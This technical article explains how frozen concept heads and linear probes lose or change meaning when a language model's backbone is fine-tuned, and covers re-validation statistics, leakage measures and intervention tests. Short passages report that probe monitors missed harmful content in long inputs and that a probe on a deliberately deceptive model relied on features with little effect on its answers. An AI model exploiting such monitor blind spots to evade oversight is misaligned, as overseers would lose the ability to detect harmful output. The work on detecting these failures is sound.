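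A confidence interval works better than a p-value as a pass criterion because it shows how large the loss could plausibly be. A large p-value does not show that the head is safe. With only 20 positives, a head could lose four and gain none, reducing recall by 20 percentage points, and the exact two-sided p-value would still be 0.125. A small p-value can also accompany an acceptable loss. In the 400-message example, accuracy fell by 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 9.3. If the retailer can accept a loss of up to 10 points, the head passes despite its small p-value. If the limit is 5 points, the head hasn't passed, but more labels would be needed to show that the loss exceeds the limit.

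### Fitting a new head as a control

To find out why a frozen head failed the test, the engineers fit a new head to the updated activations, using labels that are not in the test sets, and compare the two heads on the same test items.

| Frozen head on new backbone | New head on new backbone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC holds, but results at the old threshold change | AUC holds | Offset shift or a change in the spread of scores |
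| AUC falls | AUC holds | Misalignment or added meaning |
| AUC falls | AUC also falls | Information lost from this layer, or stored in a form that a linear head can't read |

A new head should be compared with one fitted to the old activations using the same labels. Suppose the original head learned from 3,000 labels and had an AUC of 0.90, which the update reduced to 0.78. The engineers have only 600 labels left for a new head, and it reaches 0.86, leaving a third of the loss unrecovered. If another head fitted to the old activations with the same 600 labels also reaches 0.86, the shortfall comes from the smaller number of labels, and there is no sign of lost information.

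Shire and Kim used a numerical rule for this control. If the AUC typically fell by at least 0.02 after refitting, and the change was negative in most cases, they counted it as a real loss of separability. If the AUC changed by no more than 0.01 and the false-positive rate was off target, they concluded that only the threshold had failed. In their data, refitting changed the AUC by a median of +0.002 across 16 sets of layers, so the information had usually survived. They wrote the rule after they had the results, which makes it more a description of their data than a test.

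If the new head in this control does badly, a head on another layer or a nonlinear head may still do well. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fit new linear probes at every layer and training step and tested them on 250 held-out examples per class. Harmfulness remained readable in most layers.

A new head that does well may rely on different features from the old head. If customers in the support transcripts often write "my details are" before an address, the new head could learn that phrase. Its success shows that the activations still predict the labels, but not that the original features survived. Contrast pairs provide some protection because both messages in a pair can contain the phrase.

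Partial recovery after refitting is also hard to interpret. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between their frozen and refitted probes doesn't show how much of the loss is due to rotation and how much to missing information. The refitting control also can't detect whether the model has stopped using information it still encodes.

### Concepts that rarely occur

If 1% of messages contain personal data, the retailer needs about 20,000 random messages to find 200 positives. At 15 seconds per message, labelling them takes 83 hours. If true recall is 80%, the recall estimate from 200 positives has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. With 20 positives, which would take 2,000 messages to find, the margin is about 17.5 points.

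Labeling only the messages that the head flags measures its precision, but not how many positives it misses. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages contain personal data, and the head flags 1,500 messages, of which 900 are true positives. A random sample of 200 flagged messages would show that about 60% are correct. The 100 missed messages are among the 98,500 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 500 unflagged messages would contain only about 0.5 of them on average.

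Engineers can label fewer messages by sampling more heavily where they expect missed positives. If 80 of the 100 missed messages are among the 5,000 that score just below the threshold, labelling a random 1,000 of those 5,000 would find about 16. Each one counts as five in the recall estimate, because the sample covered a fifth of the group. They still need a smaller sample of the remaining unflagged messages, since drift may have pushed some positives far below the threshold.

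A second detector can also propose candidates. For example, a simple pattern search will find many card numbers that the head missed. The second detector should not read the same backbone, because an update might then make both detectors miss the same messages. The engineers can also store confirmed positives and reuse them after every update, which spreads the work of finding them over many tests. They should add new ones regularly, because a fixed collection won't include new ways of writing about personal data.

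A test set with extra positives gives valid estimates of recall and the false-positive rate as long as its positives and negatives are typical of those in live traffic. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common positives are. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about 99% of flags are correct in a balanced test set, but only about 45% are correct in live traffic with 1% positives. Predicted probabilities also need to be checked at the real frequency of positives.

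### Testing thousands of heads

Large concept models have more heads to test, which leads to more false alarms. Steerling-8B has a library of more than 33,000 concepts. If an update changed none of their heads, engineers who tested each at the 5% level would still expect about 1,650 false alarms. With the retailer's p-value of 0.0005 as the threshold, they would expect 16 or 17.

The strictest common remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each head's p-value must then be below 0.05/33,000, or about 1.5 in a million, so the result with 36 losses and 12 gains is no longer significant. With twice as many labels and the same proportions, McNemar's statistic would be 24 and the p-value about 1 in a million, just below the threshold. The correction therefore requires about twice as many labels to detect a change of this size, and more for smaller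 changes.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false alarms among the heads it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/33,000, and flags that head and all those before it. A p-value of 0.0005 can meet this condition only at rank 330 or later, so the procedure flags a head with that p-value if hundreds of heads have clearly changed, but not if only a few have.

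Engineers can also retest the flagged heads with new labels. A second test at the 5% level would leave only about 83 of the 1,650 false alarms, and the other heads would need no new labels. But a head that really drifted would have to fail both tests to be detected. If each test detects such a head 80% of the time, the two together detect it only 64% of the time.

None of these methods provides the labels. At 200 positive labels per concept, the library would need 6.6 million. Madsen and colleagues trained an automatic annotator to label their training text, and a similar one could label test items. The test would then measure agreement with the annotator, so people would still have to check samples of its labels, particularly for concepts whose heads seem to have changed.

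### Predicting which heads will fail

If engineers can't test every head at once, they need to decide where to start. Duan tried to predict the damage before scoring anything on the updated model. The predictors estimated how much a frozen head's AUC would change, using four groups of features:

- **Basic facts about the case:** the model, the concept, the kind of update and the layer.
- **Results on the original model:** AUC, calibration error and recall at fixed false-positive rates.
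- **Signs of fragility:** for example, how far the AUC was above 0.75, and whether the update's purpose matched the head's concept.
- **Geometry of the old activations and head:** for example, the length of w, the distance between the class averages and the ratio of variation between classes to variation within them.

Duan trained four standard types of model on these features, including random forests, and compared them with eight baseline lookup tables. The tables predict the average change in similar past cases, such as all cases with the same update and concept. Duan scored the predictions by *Spearman correlation*, which compares the predicted order of the heads with the actual order. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

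To test whether the predictions extend to new situations, Duan repeatedly left out one group of cases, trained on the rest and predicted the missing group. Duan decided beforehand that success meant beating the best lookup table by 0.05 in at least two of the four schemes.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
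| One concept | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

The predictor passed in three of the four schemes. It failed on new models, where it had only one other model to learn from. This failure is a serious problem for a team that wants to apply Duan's results to its own model.

The result for a new family of updates may also be weaker than it looks. Duan counts LoRA adapters and the same adapters merged into the weights as two families, although they damaged almost the same heads. When one family was left out of the training data, the data still contained near-copies of its cases from the other. The predictor could use an adapter's purpose to connect the two, whereas a lookup table had to use broader averages.

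Basic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.669, which rose to 0.703 when Duan added the other three groups. Of those three, geometry contributed the most, at 0.022. A team could therefore get much of the predictive power from a record of which concepts and updates have caused problems before.

Duan's predictor helps engineers choose which heads to test first. Testing the 30% of heads with the greatest predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than choosing heads with a lookup table or at random. Random selection would find 30% of the big drops. If the 38 points are measured against random selection, the predictor finds at most about 68%, and almost a third are in the untested heads.

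Duan describes the predictor's role as "triage, not certification" and says it must not replace measurement. The predictor's errors are too large for certification. Even with all the features, its predictions of the AUC change were off by 0.024 on average, while the median AUC loss under LoRA was 0.037. It also predicts only changes in AUC, so it could rank a head as safe even if an offset shift will make that head's threshold useless.

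### Which events should trigger a test

Duan recommends a full test after any update that trains the weights and quick spot checks after quantization.

A head is worth testing again even after a short training run. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on three datasets for 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the frozen threshold was furthest off after 25 steps with every dataset. The content of the dataset mattered more than the length of training. Two safety datasets moved the false-positive rate from its target by 5 to 7 times as much as a general instruction dataset, measured on a logarithmic scale. They trained each combination of dataset and length only once, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

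A head needs retesting even when the old and new backbones produce similar activations. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard measure of activation similarity never fell below 0.993 (the maximum is 1) at any layer, but the head's false-positive rate more than tripled.

A check that needs no new labels can run after every change to the system, including new templates and settings. Engineers store a set of messages without personal data and count how many the head flags in each new version. In Shire and Kim's 156 cases, this count detected 93.6% of the damaged cases and correctly cleared 88.6% of the others. An estimate from the mean and spread of the scores did about as well. A general test for any change in the distribution of scores detected 96.6% of the damaged cases but cleared only 54.3% of the others, so it would often trigger unnecessary full tests.

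Counting flags on negatives doesn't measure how many positives the head misses, so the retailer should run the full test after every fine-tuning run, even if the count looks normal. If the count is unusual, the retailer should run the test immediately.

Some reasons to retest a head have nothing to do with the backbone. If the retailer decides that delivery instructions count as personal data, the old labels no longer match the definition, and the engineers have to revise them before they can judge the head. New kinds of input also call for a retest. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes Google DeepMind probes trained on short inputs. Simple linear probes that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, where a small harmful part has little effect on the average. If the retailer starts to accept whole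 email threads, it needs a new labelled set of long messages, even if the model has not changed.

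## Why a head can pass its accuracy test after its meaning has changed

A head can be as accurate on re-validation as it was before an update even though its output has changed meaning. The head may now respond to a kind of message that the test set lacks, or its score may carry information about the task as well as the concept. The score may also be as accurate as before, but the model no longer uses it. Each case requires a different test.

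### Messages that the test set lacks

Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 messages in a week. Of these, 200 contain personal data, and 400 others are refund requests. Before fine-tuning, the head flags 180 of the 200 messages with personal data and 1% of all the others. Fine-tuning on support transcripts then gives it an added meaning, and it starts to flag most refund requests:

| Messages | Number | Flagged before | Flagged after |
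|---|---|---|---|
| With personal data | 200 | 180 | 180 |
| Refund requests | 400 | 4 | 300 |
| All others | 9,400 | 94 | 94 |

Precision fell from 65% (180 of 278 flagged messages) to 31% (180 of 574), so more than two thirds of the flagged messages now contain no personal data.

The engineers collected their old test set when the shop handled refunds by phone, so the set has no refund requests. On that set, the head still catches 90% of the positives and flags 1% of the negatives. Every test message gets the same result as before, so McNemar's test, which counts only the messages whose results changed, finds no difference.

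Adding refund requests in their natural proportion hardly helps if the engineers look only at AUC. AUC is an average over the negatives, and refund requests make up 400 of the 9,800. Even if every refund request now scored above every message with personal data, AUC would fall by at most 400/9,800, or 0.041, which is below Duan's limit of 0.05 for a big drop. The false-positive rate at the old threshold is more informative, since it rises from 1% to 4%.

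The first sign of trouble in live traffic would be the rise in flags from 278 to 574. A week in which more customers send their addresses could cause the same rise, so someone has to read a random sample of the flagged messages. In a sample of 100, about 52 would be refund requests, which a reader would soon notice. The engineers can then add refund requests to the test set and score them on both backbones.

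The relations between heads may provide another clue. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies how an unlabelled influence can distort the relation between two named concepts while a model's predictions stay accurate. In its example, the concepts are a traveller's distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface of the Earth, one distance grows as the other shrinks, but going underground shortens both. In 50 simulations, comparing concept directions distinguished a round Earth from a flat one when the comparison accounted for their effect on the prediction, but an ordinary geometric comparison did not. The paper did not test fine-tuned backbones. But if the retailer's "personal data" and "angry customer" scores were unrelated before an update and now rise together, the engineers should look for a kind of message that raises both.

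### Surface cues before any drift

A head may have responded to the wrong thing from the beginning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that really detects how common a word is. If an update leaves such a cue intact, the head passes re-validation as well as it did before, still by detecting the cue instead of the intended concept.

Tsatsos checked for this by comparing his heads for unsafe prompts with classifiers that used only the text, not the language model's activations. The best classifier counted and weighted sequences of three to five characters, so it could use spelling and vocabulary but little else.

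On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, and the heads on the four base models scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. The heads therefore used information in the activations that these character counts did not capture. But on the independent OR-Bench prompts, their advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. It was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

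The heads' false alarms also suggest that they partly detect the appearance of harm, as Tsatsos concludes. On the base models, they flagged 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, so they had this weakness before any update. Tsatsos's conclusion depends on OR-Bench's labels, which come from automated moderation rather than an independent judgement of each prompt.

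The choice of negative examples can hide the problem completely. When Tsatsos compared harmful prompts with alarming instructions, no head had an AUC above 0.840. When the same harmful prompts were compared with ordinary instructions, every head had an AUC of at least 0.944.

The retailer could train a text classifier on the labels it used for the personal-data head. This classifier doesn't use the backbone, so its scores stay the same through every update. Suppose it reaches an AUC of 0.84 by counting digits and street words, and the head reaches 0.85 both before and after fine-tuning. That doesn't prove that the head relies on digits, but the test set can't distinguish a head that does from one that recognises personal data. The retailer could use contrast pairs to tell them apart.

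### Accurate scores with extra information

A score can also agree perfectly with its labels and still carry information that the concept does not contain. Suppose four kinds of message are equally common, and the head gives them these scores:

| Message | Score |
|---|---|
| Personal data, urgent | 0.9 |
| Personal data, not urgent | 0.6 |
| No personal data, urgent | 0.4 |
| No personal data, not urgent | 0.1 |

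With a threshold of 0.5, the head makes no mistakes, and its AUC is 1. But the exact score also shows whether the message is urgent, although personal data and urgency are unrelated here. A later part of the model can therefore predict urgency from a score named "personal data present".

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case in which this leakage would be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the tumour grade. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

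Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the concept loss had a low weight. Removing concepts that the task needed also increased leakage, in 14 of 15 comparisons. They did not study frozen heads, but both conditions can arise in fine-tuning, because it can run without a concept loss and the new task may need concepts that are missing from the list.

#### Three ways to measure leakage

Parisini and colleagues use *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For a true concept c, its predicted score ĉ and a task label y, their concepts-task leakage score is

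CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

where I is mutual information and H(y), the *entropy* of the label, is the uncertainty about it beforehand. In the urgency example, half the messages are urgent, so H(y) is 1 bit. The score reveals the whole bit, and the true concept reveals nothing. CTL is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, its maximum. They also define an interconcept score (ICL) for extra information about other concepts.

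Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the predicted scores add when the true concepts are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate leakage, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the predicted scores. The estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. Their results depended on the type of classifier, and some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable. They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage.

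Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) present the third measure, LEAK, in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*. They sort the concepts from weakest to strongest correlation between their true values and the task label. They then train a linear classifier on the first concept, on the first two, and so on, once with true values and once with predicted ones. If the predicted values give better label predictions, they must contain information about the label that the true values lack. LEAK averages these gains and scales them so that the maximum is 1.

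In tests on images of simple 3D objects, a standard bottleneck model had a concept AUC of 0.99 and a leakage score (LEAK) of 0.18. Another model had a LEAK of 0.06, but its concept AUC was 0.24. A low leakage score therefore doesn't mean the concepts are good.

LEAK can also miss information that a linear classifier can't use. In the urgency example, a single cut-off on the score identifies urgency at most 75% of the time, although the four scores together determine it exactly.

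#### Comparing leakage before and after fine-tuning

For a head that outputs a single number, engineers can compare all three measures across an update if they use the same messages, concept and task labels, and estimation method. The parts of CTL and LEAK that depend on the true concepts then stay fixed, so any change comes from the scores. If the task changes from predicting urgency to setting a level of caution, they should measure leakage about each label on both backbones.

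CTL can miss leakage in a head that has also become less accurate. Suppose the score loses 0.3 bits of label information that came from the concept and gains 0.2 bits from elsewhere. The difference is negative, so CTL is zero. Makonnen and colleagues' measure avoids this problem in principle, because it counts only what the score adds to the true concept. Neither measure detects an offset shift, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change how much information the scores carry.

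Some concept models represent each concept as an embedding. Parisini and colleagues warn that the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the embedding's length. Engineers therefore can't compare the estimate for an old model that uses 16 numbers per concept with one for a successor that uses 32.

### Setting a concept by hand

The *intervention test* shows how a model's output depends on a concept. An engineer replaces the concept's predicted score with the true value, or with a deliberately wrong one, and checks whether the output changes as it should. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats this as the practical way to tell a model that uses its concepts to produce its output from one that only displays them.

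Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that look the same in accuracy tests and behave very differently in this one. For each model, they replaced all predicted concepts with the true values. They then compared its task accuracy with that of a task head trained directly on the true values. The last column shows the shortfall:

| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention loss |
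|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, probabilities | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Toy table, logits | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| Simple 2D shapes, stronger concept loss | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Simple 2D shapes, weaker concept loss | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Simple 3D scenes, stronger concept loss | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple 3D scenes, weaker concept loss | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

Both 3D models predict every concept and label correctly. But the second model's task head relies on extra information in the scores, so its accuracy collapses when it receives only the true values.

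According to Parisini and colleagues, a loss of this kind in a bottleneck model is clear evidence of leakage, but a good result doesn't rule leakage out. Concept-embedding models with more leakage can even respond better to interventions, possibly because training for this type of model often includes corrected concepts.

The full replacement test also can't detect drift in a strict bottleneck, because the backbone no longer affects the prediction once engineers have replaced all the concept values. As long as the task head stays the same, the result is identical before and after fine-tuning, however far the frozen concept heads have drifted. To find drift, engineers have to replace only some of the values and leave the others as the new backbone produces them.

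If correcting a concept barely changes the output, that suggests the model no longer uses the concept, as in the retailer's reply stage after fine-tuning. But some concepts have little effect from the start, so the engineers should record the effect of a standard set of corrections before the update and repeat them on the new model. Steerling-8B's output scores are sums, so they can also calculate how much each concept contributes.

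### Partial corrections and benign leakage

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete, so some leakage is necessary. For example, if "scales" is missing from the list, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles unless that information reaches the prediction in another way. Without leakage, the model would be less accurate, and its concepts still wouldn't fully explain the label. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. To encourage benign leakage, he proposes training the model on the task with all its concepts set to their true values.

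Parisini and colleagues are stricter and conclude that a task isn't suited to a concept-based model with the given data if the available concepts can't predict it and there are no further labels.

Verghese and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign but show that the earlier conditions for benign leakage are too weak. People usually correct only one or two concepts, and this can make the prediction worse even if correcting all of them would improve it.

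Suppose the reply stage computes caution as 0.8 times the sum of the personal-data score and the anger score. For one message, these scores should be 2 and 1, but the heads give 1 and 2. The errors cancel, so the caution is still the correct 2.4. If an employee corrects only the personal-data score, the caution rises to 3.2. Correcting the anger score too brings it back to 2.4.

A side channel can cause the same harm with a single concept. Suppose a frozen head's score for a message has drifted from 2 to 1, and fine-tuning has made the side channel add 0.8 to compensate. The caution is still correct, at 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.6. But correcting the score to 2 now raises the caution to 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 = 2.4, which is too high. Fine-tuning can therefore make a correct intervention harmful without making the output less accurate.

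Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can increase the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount, even under conditions close to those proposed for benign leakage. The first proposed condition is that the side channel contains all the task information in the input that the named concepts lack. The second is that each concept's own information stays in its score. The cases they construct meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes.

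Such extreme cases don't show how much harm to expect in practice, so they also trained models on bird photographs, with 80 sets of 50 concepts. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Training on fully corrected concepts, as Espinosa Zarlenga had suggested, made correcting all the concepts helpful on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. Penalizing every correction that increased the loss reduced this share to 51.4%, and task accuracy stayed at about 78%.

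The percentages include even tiny increases. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it, so most harmful steps were small. Harmful steps were larger and more frequent when the concept set left out more of the information needed for the task.

Verghese and colleagues did not fine-tune the models for a new task. But an update can change what the side channel contains and which errors cancel, so leakage that was benign before the update may become harmful. The retailer should repeat the corrections its staff make in practice, one or two at a time, on the updated model.

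### Testing a head that only monitors

The assistant doesn't take the score from the retailer's original personal-data head as input, so engineers have to change the activations to test whether the assistant uses the same information. They can remove the part along w and let the assistant continue from the edited activation. For w = (2, −1) and the activation (1.2, 0.3), this means subtracting 0.42 × w = (0.84, −0.42), which leaves (0.36, 0.72), a vector at right angles to w. If the reply changes much more than after an equally large edit in a random direction, the assistant was using information along w.

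Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. A linear probe read the model's activations just before the answer. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked these by their alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by their estimated effect on the answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

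They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped between "true" and "false". Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score more than removing the shared ones did. A probe can therefore depend heavily on features that have little effect on the answer.

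The contrast is partly built into the method, because features counted as shared only if they had a large estimated effect on the answer. It was also smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The main experiment covers one probe on one model, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar result in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the features behind a probe's score were largely different from those that drove the generated text.

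If the retailer's head relies on such features, fine-tuning could make the assistant repeat card numbers without affecting the head's accuracy. The engineers can check for this by running the removal test on both backbones. Suppose removing the direction changes 20% of replies to messages with personal data before the update and 3% afterwards. The model then depends less on the information the head reads, but it may still use personal data represented in another direction. To find out, the engineers would need to fit a new head, remove its direction as well, and check the replies again.

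## Keeping concept meanings fixed while the backbone trains

Re-validation detects a change in meaning only after the update. Engineers who control the fine-tuning run can try to prevent the change by continuing to train on concept labels, penalising departures from the old scores or activations, or continuing to feed the heads activations from the old backbone.

### Training on concept labels as well

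The most direct method is to keep the concept loss while fine-tuning the backbone. The retailer would mix its labelled messages into the support transcripts and minimise the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, as in joint training but with the head's weights fixed.

The weight λ determines how strongly the concept loss pulls the activations back through the frozen head. Suppose the task loss pushes down the score of a message with personal data, with a constant strength a. The usual concept loss, cross-entropy, pushes it up with strength λ(1 − p), where p is the head's probability for that message. The score stops moving when the two are equal:

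p = 1 − a/λ

For a = 0.1 and λ = 1, the probability settles at 0.9. With λ = 0.2 it settles at 0.5, a common threshold, and with λ below 0.1 the score keeps falling. The concept loss therefore limits drift but doesn't rule it out, and a λ that protects one concept may be too small for another that the task pulls on harder. The concept loss also protects only the kinds of message in the labelled set, and task information can still leak into an accurate score.

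### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs kept a concept loss through all three stages of training Steerling-8B, its eight-billion-parameter language model. The backbone is a transformer that learns to fill in masked tokens, predicting the tokens within a block together and using earlier blocks as context. Madsen and colleagues pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, continued with 150 billion tokens that included more code and mathematics (*mid-training*), and then trained it on instructions (*post-training*). They annotated the data for all three stages with concepts.

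The concept module receives the backbone's activation h. One small network computes a probability for each *known* concept, which has a name and labels. Another does the same for a much larger set of *unknown* concepts, which have neither. Every concept also has an embedding, a vector as long as h, and the module adds up these embeddings in proportion to the probabilities. The output head then reads

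h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ is the sum for the known concepts, û is the sum for the unknown ones, and the residual ε is whatever remains of h, that is, h − k̂ − û.

By this definition, the three parts always add up to h. Without a further change to training, the prediction would be the same with or without the concept module, and the language-modelling loss would send no gradient to the concept networks. Madsen and colleagues therefore apply dropout to the residual during training, randomly removing some of it so that the model can't rely on it. The company's earlier, stricter design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), passes only k̂ + û to the output head, so every prediction has to go through a known or an unknown concept.

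Training combines four losses:

- The *language-modelling loss* penalises wrong predictions of the masked tokens.
- The *concept loss* compares the known concepts' probabilities with their labels.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the embeddings of the concepts that the labels mark as present.
- The *independence loss* penalises covariance between k̂ and û, which discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones.

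The labels apply to whole chunks of text, typically about 150 tokens long, rather than to individual tokens. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the chunk's masked tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64. The result is the same whichever token has the 0.5. A personal-data unit could thus stop responding to the street name and start responding to the "Dear Sir or Madam" above it without increasing the loss, as long as the two occur in the same chunks.

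### What Steerling's figures can show

Guide Labs reports these values after each stage:

| Stage | Concept loss | Concept contribution | Alignment | Independence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.002 | 0.851 | 3.73 | 1.907 |
| Mid-training | 0.002 | 0.876 | 3.77 | 1.546 |
| Post-training | 0.002 | 0.893 | 3.81 | 2.863 |

The steady concept loss is less reassuring than it looks, because its published formula averages over all known concepts, and almost all of them are absent from any given chunk. The library has 33,732 labels. In a test on held-out text, the model that assigns them gave each chunk about eight. A concept module that ignored the text and assigned every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002. Steerling's concept heads may be far better than that, but we can't tell from this loss. A few broken heads would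 also barely change it. If the loss of 100 concepts rose tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02, the average would rise by only 0.00005.

*Concept contribution* is the share of the prediction that comes from concepts rather than the residual. Its rise suggests that the model still uses its concepts as a group, although it may have stopped using some. For *alignment*, a judge model rates how well a concept's name fits the words associated with it, such as the tokens that its embedding makes more likely. A frozen head's meaning depends on which passages activate the concept, but this rating only tests what the concept adds to the output.

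The independence loss rose by 85% in post-training, although the accompanying text describes a decrease. A rise could mean that the unknown concepts had begun to duplicate the known ones, which would make correcting a known concept less effective. But the loss, as Ismail and colleagues define it, squares the covariance between k̂ and û, so it also grows with the size of these vectors. If both became 17% longer and their correlation stayed the same, the loss would also rise by about 85%.

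Madsen and colleagues turned off the interpretability losses, including the concept loss, during short phases of training for steering. More importantly, Steerling's concept heads aren't frozen but train together with the backbone, so the heads and activations could both have changed while their agreement with the labels held. Measuring how much the concept loss contributed would also require a matching model that went through the same later stages without it.

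### Labels from another model

Steerling's 11 billion chunks were too many for people to label, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model write free-form tags for 44 million of them. They grouped about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, merged the clusters into a library of concepts, and then trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign the concepts to any text.

An annotator helps against drift because it doesn't use Steerling's activations, so it gives a passage the same labels before and after every update. But if the same annotator labeled both the training and test data, a head's agreement with those labels is weak evidence that the head has the right meaning. For example, if the annotator marks every message with a street name as personal data, the head learns the same mistake and the test counts it as correct.

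The annotator's quality therefore matters. On held-out chunks, a judge model rated the relevance of the annotator's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average, and that of the original tags at 3.62. A rating of 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present, and Madsen and colleagues count it as a success. People who rated small samples from the earlier steps gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the judge's.

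Madsen and colleagues also asked people to rate the concept names. They showed participants lists of words typical of 34 concepts, with several candidate names for each. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written scored 3.50. This is good evidence that people can understand the names, but it doesn't show that the annotator applies them to the right passages.

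Missing labels cause a further problem. The annotator's training data marks only concepts that are present, so its training treats unmarked concepts as unknown, but Steerling's concept loss treats them as absent. If the annotator misses an address, Steerling's training pushes down the address concept's score for that passage.

### What happens without the concept loss

In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) make the comparison missing from Steerling's figures, using much smaller models for medical records. They fit a shallow decision tree to early data and freeze it. Each leaf of the tree is a concept, defined by a rule such as "over 60, with high blood pressure" (an invented example). A small network learns to predict the leaf from the patient's data, and a linear layer predicts the diagnosis from the leaf probabilities. The network and the linear layer both keep training as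 new groups of patients arrive.

The tree can label any record automatically, so training can keep using the concept loss indefinitely. Cho and colleagues also use *replay*, which mixes stored records from earlier groups into each update. They measured *concept agreement*, the share of patients for whom the network's most probable leaf matches the tree's. The middle columns of the table show how well the model still diagnoses earlier groups of patients. The heart disease figure is an AUC, and the diabetes figure is an F1 score averaged over three classes.

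| Version | Heart disease, earlier groups | Diabetes, earlier groups | Concept agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| No replay | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| New tree for each group | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| No concept loss | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Removing the concept loss reduced agreement by far the most, while removing replay mainly affected the diagnoses. This supports keeping the concept loss on, with some reservations. The paper labels the version without the concept loss λ = 0, but in its formula λ multiplies the diagnosis loss. The low agreement suggests that the researchers did remove the concept loss, since a network trained only on that loss should have matched the tree well. The paper also doesn't specify whether they removed it from the beginning or only during the updates.

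Agreement is also easier to achieve when a tree has few leaves. Each leaf must contain at least 50 training patients, and the heart disease data has only 180, so its tree can have at most three. The intensive-care data, with 30,000 training records, is a harder test. Agreement there was 0.77 without replay, 0.81 with 512 stored records and 0.84 with 8,192.

The rules that define Cho and colleagues' concepts never change, which is why they describe the concepts' meanings as stable. But the diagnosis depends on the leaves the network predicts, and even with the full method, these differed from the tree's for 9% to 19% of patients, depending on the dataset. The retailer has the same problem if its written definition of personal data stays the same but its head's behaviour changes.

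Few concepts have a rule that can label every input. If the retailer had a reliable rule for personal data, it wouldn't need a head. It can write nearly reliable rules for parts of the concept, such as a pattern that recognises card numbers, and use that pattern to label new transcripts during fine-tuning. The concept loss would then protect the head's response to card numbers but not to addresses.

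### Holding the old scores in place

If there are no labels for the new data, the old model can supply targets. Before fine-tuning, the engineers run the support transcripts through the old backbone and store the concept scores. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty for departing from them:

(β/2) × (new score − old score)²

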